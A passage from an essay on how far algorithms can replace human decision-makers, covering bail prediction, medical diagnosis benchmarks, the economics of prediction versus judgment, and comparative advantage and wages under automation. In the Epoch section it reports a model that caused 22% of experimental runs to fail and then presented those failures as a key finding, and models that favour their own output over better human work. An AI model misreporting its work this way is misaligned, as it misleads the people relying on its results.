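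The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation, the researchers jailed as many people as the judges had but chose them by the algorithm's ranking, and missed court appearances fell by 24.7%. Alternatively, they could jail 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed appearances.

Estimating these figures required dealing with a gap in the records, known as the selective-labels problem. The court learns whether a defendant would return only if the judge releases him. Suppose the algorithm would free a man whom the judge jailed, because men with similar files nearly always returned. The judge may have known something that wasn't in the file, such as the man saying in court that he would leave town. If judges regularly jail people for good reasons like this, the men they release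 are safer than the men they jail, even when their files look the same. An algorithm that learned only from the released men would then underestimate the risk of freeing the others, and the simulation would overstate its success.

Researchers can work around this gap because it affects only cases where the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed. If the algorithm would jail someone the judge released, the court already knows what he did. Strict and lenient judges in New York also see similar defendants, since cases mostly go to whoever is on duty. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, and a strict one releases 80. If the algorithm then picks the riskiest ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, each method leaves 80 free, and one can count the missed appearances in both groups without guessing about anyone. The researchers ran this test with their real data, and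 the algorithm's group did better than the strict judges'. Their headline figures still involve estimates for jailed defendants.

Banks have the same gap in their data for every applicant they turn down, and Dawes had it too. The professors in his study rated only students whom the committee had admitted. These may have included some with poor grades whom it had picked for good reasons, so his comparison may have understated the committee's accuracy.

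Even complete records would not settle whether the algorithm made better decisions, because the judges may have had aims that the data left out. A judge might jail a man who would certainly return to court but might hurt his girlfriend first, or release a mother because nobody else can look after her children. If an algorithm improves court attendance by ignoring such things, it is better only at the one aim that the researchers scored. The researchers found that arrests for new crimes, including violent ones, also fell under the algorithm's ranking, and that they could reduce racial disparities in jailing and still keep gains. They had no way to check the effect on defendants' children.

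The researchers also built a formula that imitated the judges, and it predicted better than they did, as had happened with the Illinois students. This suggests that the information judges picked up in the courtroom, beyond what was in the file, made their predictions worse overall. But no judge used the algorithm in the study, so the gains are estimates of what a court could achieve if it followed the algorithm's ranking.

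The results also do not carry over to every product sold as a risk score. American courts have consulted a commercial tool called COMPAS for more than a million defendants. It uses over 130 variables that its maker does not disclose. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Dawes's results with equal weights also give reason to doubt that such a tool needs 130 variables.

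### Deciding what to ask

In all these studies, the machine worked from a file that people had put together. A doctor meeting a new patient has to decide what belongs in that file, a task Dawes left to experts.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study that tests this part too, which was published in *Science* that October. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the design in *SDBench*. The doctor or the AI system first gets a short summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests one step at a time before giving a final diagnosis. A program called the gatekeeper has the full case record and replies to each request. If the record lacks a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one. Another program then compares the final diagnosis with the one in the record and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

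Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, directs a simulated panel of medical experts who discuss the case. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system first chooses what to ask about the patient's history, then picks tests based on the answers, and revises its working hypotheses as it goes.

The hardest test cases were 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, got 83% right, while physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and the physicians 47%. A version designed to save money got 81% of the hard cases right, with estimated test costs less than half those of comparison systems.

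The physicians' 36% came from generalists working alone, who would normally call a specialist about a baffling patient. The journal's cases come from Massachusetts General Hospital, where doctors eventually found the answer, so the study hardly shows that these cases are beyond human medicine. The system's lead also depends on whether physicians can look things up. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system scored up to 85% in an earlier round, more than four times the physicians' rate. In the new round, it scored a little over twice the rate of physicians who could use references and nearly four times the rate of those who could not.

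The emergency cases are harder to dismiss, because generalists see patients like these all the time. But these cases were also simulated, so the patients couldn't get worse while they waited, and nobody had to examine them. The score also measures correct diagnoses rather than whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients would talk to the system, and researchers would compare its assessments with those of physicians.

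An earlier study in *Science* tested OpenAI's o1 on real emergency-department cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency diagnoses, against 55% for physicians. That lead is much smaller, but o1 is an older model, from 2024. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), from epocrates, advises doctors to use such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients.

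### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to rules. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the movies tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the formula, because it doesn't account for injuries. Experts often defend their role in this way, since there is always some fact that the people who wrote the rule didn't think of.

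Meehl accepted the broken-leg example but thought that experts claim to see such exceptions far too often. A broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on movie-going is obvious, while an expert's reason for overruling a formula may be only that the applicant seemed sincere. An accurate rule is also hard to improve by overruling it. Suppose a rule gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and an expert overrules it in 20. Each time, she either corrects a mistake or makes one, so she improves on the rule only if it was wrong in more than half of those 20 cases. If she chose them at random, she would on average correct four mistakes and make sixteen, leaving 68 cases right instead of 80.

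People can easily overrate exceptions, because a formula's mistakes can look silly. Dawes knew of one hospital that tried a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis. As far as he knew, no clinician had ever been more accurate than the formula, but the hospital stopped using it because it made obvious errors, even though the hospital's clinicians presumably made more errors that were harder to notice.

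The objection has also lost some of its force because newer systems are not limited to a fixed list of facts. MAI-DxO, for example, could ask the professor how he is feeling. It led by 47 points on the journal's cases, which doctors had published because they were so unusual, and by 33 on more typical ones. If people had the advantage in unusual cases, its lead should have been smaller on the journal's. A generalist may never see a patient with a particular rare disease, but a language model has probably been trained on much of what doctors have written about it.

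A new case is different from a rare one. Every disease in the journal's cases already had a name, but there is no literature on a disease that appeared last week, and no repayment data on borrowers affected by a law passed yesterday. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* warns that algorithms do not necessarily beat people in some deeply uncertain settings. In medicine, there is some evidence that language models tend to settle on one diagnosis too early when several are still possible, according to M3 Global Research's summary of a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*. But experts don't have much of a record on new cases either. Meehl's method needs many similar cases with known outcomes, and where there are none, people have to choose between the expert and the machine on other grounds.

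### Noussair's inference

Charles Noussair, an experimental economist at the University of Arizona, argued in a 2017 lecture that human decisions are biased, and inferred that artificial entities would make a growing share of economic decisions. Experimental economists have documented many biases. In laboratory markets that he and others have run, for example, traders regularly pay far more for an asset than its dividends are worth, even though the experimenters have told them how the dividends work.

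The evidence since Meehl supports the premise that machines decide better than people for many repeated decisions, and noise gives people a further disadvantage that Noussair's argument doesn't need. It is less certain that people will hand more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. In 1979, 25 years after Meehl's book, Dawes knew of only four universities that used a formula to select applicants, and even those used it just for a first screening. In 1970 he had proposed a point system for cutting fellowships at Oregon, and somebody told him that one can't systematize human judgment. The university adopted such a system six months later, once the committee realized that it could not defend cuts based on intuition. The committee chose the system because it could justify it to others, which doesn't show that it thought the system was more accurate. Firms may adopt formulas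 sooner, since a bank whose officers lend according to their moods will lose money to a more consistent competitor.

Machines could make most economic decisions without their aims replacing ours. When we call a decision biased, we assume that it fails to serve some aim. Overpaying is a mistake for a trader because he wants to make money. That gives him a reason to let a machine trade for him, but not to let it trade for some other purpose. In the bail study, New York could use the same predictions to reduce missed court dates or to jail fewer people, but the algorithm could not determine which goal to prefer.

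Dawes also recounts a 1974 dispute over police bullets in Denver, which shows to what extent better prediction can help settle such a question. The police wanted a hollow-point bullet because it was more likely to stop an attacker from shooting back. Civil-liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries, and both sides called in ballistics experts to argue their case. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked the ballistics experts only how well each bullet would achieve it. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so the psychologists gave the aims equal weight. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the one the police were using and was also less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it.

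The ballistics ratings eliminated nearly all the bullets, because each was worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm. To choose among the eight that remained, somebody had to decide how much an officer's safety should count against the injuries of the person he shoots, and knowing more about ballistics would not have helped with that.

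## Prediction and judgment: which part of a decision a machine takes over

The psychologists in Denver split the decision about bullets as economists would, into prediction and judgment. If machines only ever take over prediction, people will still set the goals of a decision, however accurate the machines become. Whether people keep that role therefore depends largely on whether judgment really is a separate job, and whether machines can do it too.

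### One prediction, two decisions

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Treating a healthy patient costs $C$, in money and side effects, and leaving a sick one untreated costs $L$. If the probability of illness is $p$, treating costs $(1-p)C$ on average and waiting costs $pL$. The doctor should therefore treat when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

A machine reads the patient's scan and puts $p$ at 0.2. If $C$ is 1 and $L$ is 9, the threshold is 0.1 and the doctor should treat, because the average loss is 0.8 from treating and 1.8 from waiting. If $C$ and $L$ are both 1, the threshold is 0.5 and she should wait, because the average loss is 0.8 from treating and 0.2 from waiting. The prediction is the same in both cases, and she can't learn the right values of $C$ and $L$ from the scan.

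Better prediction can still make the relative harm of different mistakes matter less. Two doctors with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 disagree only about patients whose risk lies in between. If a test put nearly everyone close to 0 or 1, they would rarely disagree, even if neither changed her mind about how harmful each mistake is. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give a similar example about credit cards. A bank that is certain a payment is fraudulent will refuse it, and only a bank that is unsure needs to know how bad it is to accept a fraud compared with turning away an honest customer. A very accurate machine could take over decisions like these almost completely without anyone teaching it judgment.

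### When the facts don't settle it

The formal model in that chapter covers harder decisions, where a person can know all the facts and still not know what to do. Textbook decision theory assumes that people already know what every outcome is worth to them. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that people must work this out by thinking about one possible situation (a "state") at a time, which delays the decision.

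In a hypothetical example, a patient has either condition A or condition B, with equal probability. Tablets are worth 10 to him in both cases. Surgery would leave him hoarse if he has A and with a stiff shoulder if he has B. Surgery is worth 20 if he can live with the side effect and −10 if he can't. For each side effect, there is a 50% chance that he can live with it. The machine predicts which condition he has, and the doctor supplies the judgment by talking to him about how he would feel after surgery.

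With neither the prediction nor the conversation, surgery is worth 5 on average, so the doctor prescribes tablets. The prediction alone doesn't help her. If she knows the patient has condition A but not whether he could bear to be hoarse, surgery is still worth 5 on average, so she still prescribes tablets.

Talking takes time, and the patient gets worse while they talk. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that one appointment settles how he feels about a side effect, and $\delta$ the share of a treatment's value that survives the wait for another appointment. By the time they have settled it, the share of the value left is on average

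$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\lambda}{1-(1-\lambda)\delta}$$

If each appointment has an even chance of success and each wait reduces the value by a quarter, $\hat{\lambda}$ is 0.8. A doctor with the prediction discusses only the side effect this patient would get. Without the prediction, she has to discuss one side effect and then, if the patient can live with it, the other, so she may face the delay twice. In either case, she can instead prescribe tablets immediately, without discussing side effects.

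| Value left after settling one side effect | Result without prediction | Result with prediction | What prediction adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10.6 | 13.5 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 12.5 | 15.0 | 2.5 |

Economists call two things complements if improving one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. When talking is very slow, the machine is useless because nobody will act on what it finds. As talking gets quicker, the machine becomes more valuable, and a better machine also makes a good listener more valuable. Near the bottom of the table, the two become substitutes, because a doctor who can quickly discuss both side effects has less need to know which one applies. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. The model supports the view that AI will raise the demand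 for human judgment, but only while judgment is slow enough that people have to ration it.

When a machine takes over prediction, the judgment left to people may pass to different people. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that it was no longer worth training radiologists. Suppose a machine estimates a one-in-three chance that a mass in a patient's liver is malignant. By the threshold formula, a biopsy is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than twice as bad as doing a needless biopsy. Somebody has to judge whether it is, and that person could be the physician who ordered the scan or someone in a new job that merges radiology with pathology. Agrawal and colleagues left open whether a radiologist was the best person to make that judgment.

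### The kind of judgment that loses value

In their earlier paper, Agrawal and colleagues found that better prediction makes some kinds of human judgment more valuable and others less valuable. The hypothetical bank described earlier earns €1,000 if a loan is repaid and loses €6,000 if the borrower defaults. If an applicant is equally likely to repay or default, lending would lose €2,500 on average, so the bank refuses unless someone has a reason to lend.

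A loan officer may notice something that isn't in the file. It could be a hidden opportunity, such as a growing business that would bring the bank a further €6,000 if it survives to repay the loan, or a hidden cost, such as a scandal that would take €6,000 off the value of even a good loan. The officer is useful only when what they notice changes the decision.

| | Officer notices an opportunity | Officer notices a cost |
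|---|---|---|
| No prediction (bank refuses by default) | Bank lends, and gains €500 on average | No change |
| Software is sure the applicant will repay (bank lends by default) | No change | Bank refuses, and saves €5,000 |

A bank without prediction software needs a loan officer who can find reasons to approve a loan. The software makes the bank lend more readily, so the officer's more useful skill becomes finding reasons to refuse. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that as prediction gets cheaper, the valuable kind of judgment shifts from finding reasons to act to finding reasons not to.

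The two papers reach different conclusions about which machine suits a person with good judgment. In the earlier paper, a person with better judgment about hidden costs is often better off with a machine that makes predictions more often but less reliably, because she can protect herself against some of the mistakes. In the later paper, better judgment makes accuracy more important than frequency. Modest changes in what "judgment" means reversed the advice, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one result.

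### Complexity

Economists have disagreed about the common assumption that machines will take the simple decisions and leave the complex ones to people. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a similar idea into their work on automation, calling it a "natural assumption" that only people could perform new and more complex tasks. Agrawal and colleagues thought this was not at all obvious.

To illustrate their reasoning, suppose that 70 of every 100 loan applications are of familiar kinds, and the bank worked out long ago what to do with each kind. Another 20 are unusual, but the software can predict how they will turn out. The last 10 are so strange that no prediction is possible, and the bank always refuses them. A machine can handle the 70 by following the bank's rules and the last 10 by refusing them all, which is very easy to program, so people decide only the 20 unusual but predictable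 applications.

The machine handles the strangest cases with little effort, but not well. Bank staff would do better only if they spent a lot of time on each case, which isn't worth it under the model's assumptions.

If the software learns to predict five of the strange cases, people have 25 to think about instead of 20. If the bank also studies what its officers decide and turns 15 of those cases into rules, people are left with 10. Whether AI gives people more to decide therefore depends on whether machines learn to predict new kinds of cases faster than firms turn people's judgment into rules. Agrawal and colleagues call this part speculation, and they don't model how firms turn judgment into rules.

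They point out that self-driving cars became possible because prediction improved and because it was already fairly easy to say what a car should do in each situation. These cars show how much judgment can be written into rules in advance. People decided beforehand when the car should brake, so nobody makes that judgment during the drive.

Complexity can also lead people to give up decisions, because their attention is limited. In the earlier paper's model, if cases where judgment matters a lot become more common, a person concentrates on those and leaves the machine in effective control of a wider range of other cases.

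### Machines that predict judgment

Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume only people can exercise judgment, so their model does not show that judgment must stay human. Their reason was that an AI had no way, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed settings, to work out what people value.

Agrawal and colleagues had already described how the assumption could fail. In the conclusion of the earlier paper, they imagined a machine that learns from a person overruling it. Each time she steps in because of a hidden cost, the machine gets another example of when such costs arise. After enough examples, it stops recommending the risky action in similar circumstances, and she no longer needs to step in.

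The threshold formula shows in simple form what the machine would learn. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose risk is 0.12 or higher and nobody whose risk is 0.08 or lower. Her threshold lies between the two, so she behaves as if leaving a sick patient untreated were roughly 7 to 11 times as bad as treating a healthy one. She may never have thought about that ratio, but the machine can now apply it to the next patient.

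The inference can easily go wrong. If the doctor privately believes her patients are sicker than the machine estimates, it will mistake her pessimism for a strong aversion to missing illness. It may also mistake the effects of her bad days for her values. The formulas that copied experts' judgments avoided this second problem by averaging out the effects of mood, but averaging doesn't correct a mistaken belief that she always holds. A machine can therefore predict her decisions even if it has inferred her values incorrectly.

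Agrawal and colleagues named three other obstacles:

- Some choices are too rare to learn from. Their example was presidential elections, which happen only every four years.
- People may refuse, for the sake of privacy, to give the machine the data it needs.
- Workers who suspect that they are training their replacement may sabotage the training.

Rarity is less of an obstacle than in 2016, because a language model doesn't learn only from one firm's past decisions. Its training data includes many people's explanations of what they care about and why, and it can propose a trade-off for a case the bank has never seen. But this judgment, like the implicit valuations Park found in commercial models, comes from strangers and the model's developers rather than the bank's directors. Sabotage may also work less well when most of the examples come from outside the bank.

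In the 2017 talk that Agrawal and colleagues recall, Kahneman also said that robots would predict people's emotions "far better than people can." If he was right, much of what is judgment in the model would become prediction. The doctor in the surgery example spends her appointments finding out whether a man would mind being hoarse. The answer depends on how he will feel, and people are often wrong about their own future feelings.

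The remaining difficulty is that people change their aims. The hypothetical bank's directors might meet and lower the cut-off because they now count the harm to borrowers. The bank's past decisions would not have revealed the new cut-off, because the directors didn't want it until that meeting. A machine might predict this change, but if it moved the cut-off before they met, it would be setting the aim itself.

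### Genius on demand

The three economists returned to the subject with much more capable machines in mind. Their 2025 chapter "Genius on Demand" appeared in a volume on transformative AI, and Agrawal and colleagues summarize it in the introduction. The chapter divides knowledge workers into routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, and geniuses, who create new knowledge. It treats AI as a sudden increase in the supply of geniuses, which pushes human geniuses toward ever more novel problems and may displace routine workers entirely.

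The new model is much less reassuring than the earlier work, which separated finding out the facts from working out what they are worth. Almost everybody does some work of the second kind. The new model separates applying existing knowledge from creating new knowledge. A loan officer who weighs the harm of a default the way her bank always has is exercising judgment, but she is also applying existing knowledge, so she would count as a routine worker under the new model.

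It also gives a reason why people may keep many decisions for a while. Geniuses are mostly useful for non-routine problems, and managers have designed most workflows so that such problems don't come up. A bank whose lending runs on fixed rules has little use for a thousand brilliant loan officers. The new geniuses are therefore underused until managers redesign the work to take advantage of them. In the meantime, people still make the decisions because firms are slow to reorganize, not because machines lack judgment.

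### When evaluation gets cheap

By 2026 some writers were asking what happens once machines can also check and rank things for almost nothing. Hill (2026) named *Judgement in the Age of Jev* after a product that TypeSafe AI released that September. Other software sends Jev a case, and it returns a decision with a probability attached, but doesn't write text. The company named it after William Stanley Jevons, the economist who observed that using a resource more efficiently can lead people to consume more of it.

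Hill suggests that the use of evaluation could grow in the same way. A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might check all of them, and score each proposal on twenty criteria instead of three. He offers this as a hypothesis and notes that it could be wrong if the extra checks are worth little or if preparing the evidence costs more than the check itself.

Automating checks could even give people more work. Suppose a bank's staff used to check 1,000 of its 10,000 payments and investigate 50. Software now checks all 10,000 and flags 200 for staff to investigate, four times as many as before.

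Two other works from 2026, both of which Hill discusses, define judgment differently, so their apparently opposite claims are mostly compatible. Lovén argues that competent-looking judgment, including selecting, ranking and certifying, is no longer scarce. West and Cosimano argue that judgment gets relatively scarcer as prediction gets cheaper, but by judgment they mean accountable action under uncertainty that nobody can remove. A machine that ranks loan applications brilliantly doesn't make that kind of judgment more plentiful, because it can't be held accountable for the result.

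Hill separates four activities that people tend to lump together. For the bank, they are roughly these:

| Activity | Question at the bank |
|---|---|
| Prediction | How likely is this applicant to default? |
| Evaluation | Does the application meet the bank's criteria? |
| Judgment | Are these the right criteria, and what should we conclude? |
| Authorization | Do we have good enough grounds to commit the money? |

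Making the first two easier doesn't necessarily make the others easier. A machine can apply a bad criterion perfectly ten thousand times a day, and running more machines may not reveal that the criterion is bad. Hill cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading language models judged the same sets of language problems. Together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

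The argument that someone must still answer for a decision is weaker protection for human control than it sounds. The directors of a bank answer for thousands of loans that they never see, and they could answer for a machine's loans in the same way. Accountability keeps a person's name on the decision, but she might have little influence over it. Hill points out that the setting that determines when software acts alone and when it asks a person can shift practical decision rights without any change to the organization chart. Whoever chooses that setting is exercising judgment, and the person who signs may not be the one who chose it. (Athey, Bryan and Gans have modeled when an organization should give a machine the final say, and whether morality requires a human decider is a further question.)

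### Epoch tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has evidence on how well current models do this sort of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models that November on tasks taken from Epoch's own work, graded by hand against the standard the group expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models, however, reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

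An earlier round in October used 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each satisfied an average of 65% of the items on the grading list. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had handed it in.

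The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to decide what mattered. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 crammed so much into a chart that readers would have struggled to see the point, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

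In the November research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had difficulty identifying the key findings. They also favored their own output over better work by people. That bias makes it harder to solve the problem with inexpensive evaluation by models. If a firm has a model write ten reports and then uses the same model to choose which one to publish, or whether to use a person's report instead, the firm may discard the best one.

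Only some of this is judgment in the economists' sense. The mistake about the token budget was a misreading of the facts, since nobody disputes that it is bad for a fifth of an experiment to fail. Picking out the key findings is closer to judgment, because a finding is key only if it matters to somebody.

These limits look temporary. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Hong and colleagues say the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. Anthropic's top score then rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. Scores from different rounds may not be strictly comparable.

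Scores on other tests of open-ended work have risen too. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and by November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for the newest model.

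Machines are further behind at creating new knowledge, the work that "Genius on Demand" leaves to people the longest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. This was a single test of one technique, and it compared the models with people's published successes rather than people's usual attempts.

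Epoch's staff decided what counted as good work in all of its tests. A model that scored 100% would meet their standard, much as the lending software applies the directors' cut-off, and Epoch would have delegated the work but still set the aim. The staff might later let a model revise the standard too, perhaps because it had become better than they were at guessing what readers want. They would still have the final say as long as they could tell a good revision from a bad one, which may be hard for people who no longer do the research themselves.

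## Comparative advantage: why people might keep work when machines are better at everything

A worker who is worse at every task can still be worth paying, as long as the better worker's time is limited. Economists have known this since David Ricardo's work on trade two centuries ago. By the same reasoning, Epoch's staff might keep doing their own research even after models become better than they are at every part of it.

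### Simon's forecast for 1985

Herbert Simon, who studied decisions in organizations and helped found the field of AI, applied Ricardo's idea of comparative advantage to computers in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) quotes the essay at length. Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to perform every human function in an organization. He still expected people to have jobs in 1985, because firms would not necessarily use machines for everything machines could do.

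Suppose, he wrote, that computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms should then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. If computers are a hundred times faster than executives at choosing investments but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, and their decisions are equally good, computers should choose the investments and executives should handle the grievances. A RAND Corporation paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), had similarly argued a year earlier that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics.

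Simon thought people had kept their greatest advantage in flexible problem-solving, flexible use of the senses and hands, and the ability to walk wherever these skills were needed. He expected computers to match the brain first, probably within ten years, and the eyes, hands and legs much later. He expected people to work in maintenance, management, design, personal services and small manual jobs not worth automating, and thought more of them might work in sales.

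Simon was right that people would still have jobs. Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, call his essay "remarkably prescient" and note that American employment grew by 56 million, or 70%, between 1969 and 1999. But comparative advantage may have had little to do with it. People often kept their work because computers in 1985 could not do most of the jobs in a firm at all. Simon's forecast about what machines could do had failed, so his argument about employment remained largely untested.

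The test is closer now. Levy and Murnane sorted tasks by how hard they were to program. Arithmetic was easy because programmers knew the rules. Predicting mortgage defaults was harder but possible, because statisticians could estimate a rule from past cases. Writing a legal brief and turning left across traffic were hardest, because nobody could state the rules. By 2026 language models draft legal briefs and driverless taxis turn left across traffic, though still nobody has written down the rules. Developers instead trained programs on enormous numbers of examples, a much larger version of what the statisticians did with mortgages.

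Simon's forecast that machines would match the human brain was therefore about half a century early. He seems to have been right that they would match the brain before the hands, since the most striking results of 2026 are in mathematics and medicine rather than manual work. But that order counts against his expectation that automation would move people out of routine maintenance and into design and management. If machines catch up with the brain first, comparative advantage should push many people the other way, into repair work.

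Langlois expected machines to remain "idiots-savants", brilliant at a narrow set of things, even if AI turned out to have no technical limits, because it is usually cheaper to simplify a machine's surroundings than to build one that can cope with anything. That is why railroad companies laid tracks. Dell could assemble computers to order very cheaply because its customers chose parts from a fixed menu, whereas the owner of a small computer shop could handle requests nobody had planned for. Langlois thought machines would keep taking over predictable work, while people would deal with the surprises that machines couldn't handle.

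Langlois didn't foresee that one general machine might serve everybody. Dell would have wasted money building an ordering system with enough common sense to handle any request. But a company that trains a language model can sell it to a computer shop, a law firm and a mathematician, and spread the cost of giving it common sense over all of them. His point about surroundings has held up better, since even the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem needed a special platform at first.

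### What a worse worker adds

Suppose a machine can write 100 analyses an hour or review 100, and a person can write 1 or review 4. The machine is more productive at both tasks, so it has the absolute advantage in each. But it gives up one analysis for every review it does, while the person gives up only a quarter of an analysis, so she has the comparative advantage in reviewing.

A firm that sells reports needs one analysis and one review for each. If it has one machine and one employee for a ten-hour day, it can use her in three ways:

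| What the person does | Machine's hours on analyses | Machine's hours on reviews | Finished reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.00 | 5.00 | 500 |
| Writes analyses | 4.95 | 5.05 | 505 |
| Reviews | 5.20 | 4.80 | 520 |

She is 25 times slower than the machine at reviewing, yet the firm gets 20 more reports a day by having her do it. If she wrote analyses instead, the firm would get only five more.

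Daniel Susskind, an economist who has written several books about automation, calls this a "general equilibrium limit". Once wages and prices have adjusted, machines will not necessarily do every task that they could do better than people, because some machines are worth more elsewhere. Recent economic models put all tasks on a spectrum, with machines doing those on one side of a cut-off and people doing the rest. The cut-off depends on what machines and people cost as well as on how productive they are. Susskind's example is that robots can fold laundry more productively than people, but it makes sense to leave the laundry to a cleaner because the robots are so expensive. (He also thinks people may keep some tasks because customers prefer a person or because morality requires one, which are separate arguments.)

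### The ceiling on pay

The same arithmetic limits what the reviewer can earn. Her four reviews an hour save the firm 0.04 machine-hours. If a machine-hour costs $10, the firm could have the machine do those reviews for $0.40, so it will not pay her more than that. For any task where a person completes $h$ units an hour, a machine completes $m$, and a machine-hour costs $p$, the ceiling is

$$\text{highest hourly wage} = p \times \frac{h}{m}$$

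The price $p$ is what the machine could earn in its best other use. If computing power is so scarce that a drug company would pay $1,000 for a machine-hour, the reviewer can ask for up to $40. If companies build data centers until a machine-hour costs $1, she can get at most 4 cents. Neither her skill at reviewing nor the machine's differs between the two cases.

The worker's ceiling also depends on which tasks the machines improve at. If they learn to review 200 reports an hour and a machine-hour still costs $10, her ceiling falls to $0.20. If they get better at designing drugs instead, and their owners can charge $20 an hour, it rises to $0.80. A worker is therefore better off when machines improve at other people's jobs than when they improve at her own.

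Simon's reassurance depended on machine time staying scarce, and he seems to have assumed that most things would stay scarce. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) dismissed the worry that automation would bring "intolerable abundance". He thought the economic problems of his generation and the next would be problems of scarcity.

Ricardo's argument doesn't guarantee that $0.40 an hour is enough to live on, as Susskind himself stresses. In some of his own models, machines push people into an ever smaller set of tasks and wages fall to zero. Other economists reach more optimistic results, but these depend heavily on the economy continuing to create new tasks in which people have the comparative advantage.

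The example also assumes that working with a person takes none of the machine's time. If sending her files and dealing with her comments takes the machine more than 2.4 minutes an hour, it could do her reviews itself in less time. The firm would then be better off without her even if she worked for free.

### Restrepo's long run

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens to wages if computing power keeps growing. He assumes that we develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in his model means knowing how to do all economically valuable work with some finite amount of computing power. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

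$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the work people do, $Q$ is the computing power assigned to that work, and $\alpha$ is the computing power needed for one unit of it. For a review in the example, $\alpha$ is 0.01 machine-hours. With AGI, $\alpha$ is finite for every task, but it may be so large that using people is cheaper.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must grow for the economy to keep growing; otherwise its value rises without limit. The economy can expand forever with a fixed amount of supplementary work, and the price of that work does not rise without limit. He suggests that bottlenecks include producing energy, advancing science, keeping order and making decisions. Supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts, customer support, the work of judges and, he suspects, academic economics.

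He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which, Restrepo points out, never required both trading partners to specialize. When one partner is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. In the table, the machine did 480 of the 520 reviews because one person could not keep up. If it had done only analyses, the firm would have finished only the 40 reports a day that she could review.

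If the firm gets a thousand machines, it can finish 500,020 reports a day. The reviewer still accounts for 20 of them, because that is what the machine time she saves can produce, but her share of output has fallen from 3.8% to 0.004%. The same thing happens to workers as a whole in Restrepo's model. Wages stop rising once they reach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the work. People doing supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than that value, since otherwise automating the work would be profitable. Output keeps growing with computing power, so labor's share of income approaches zero.

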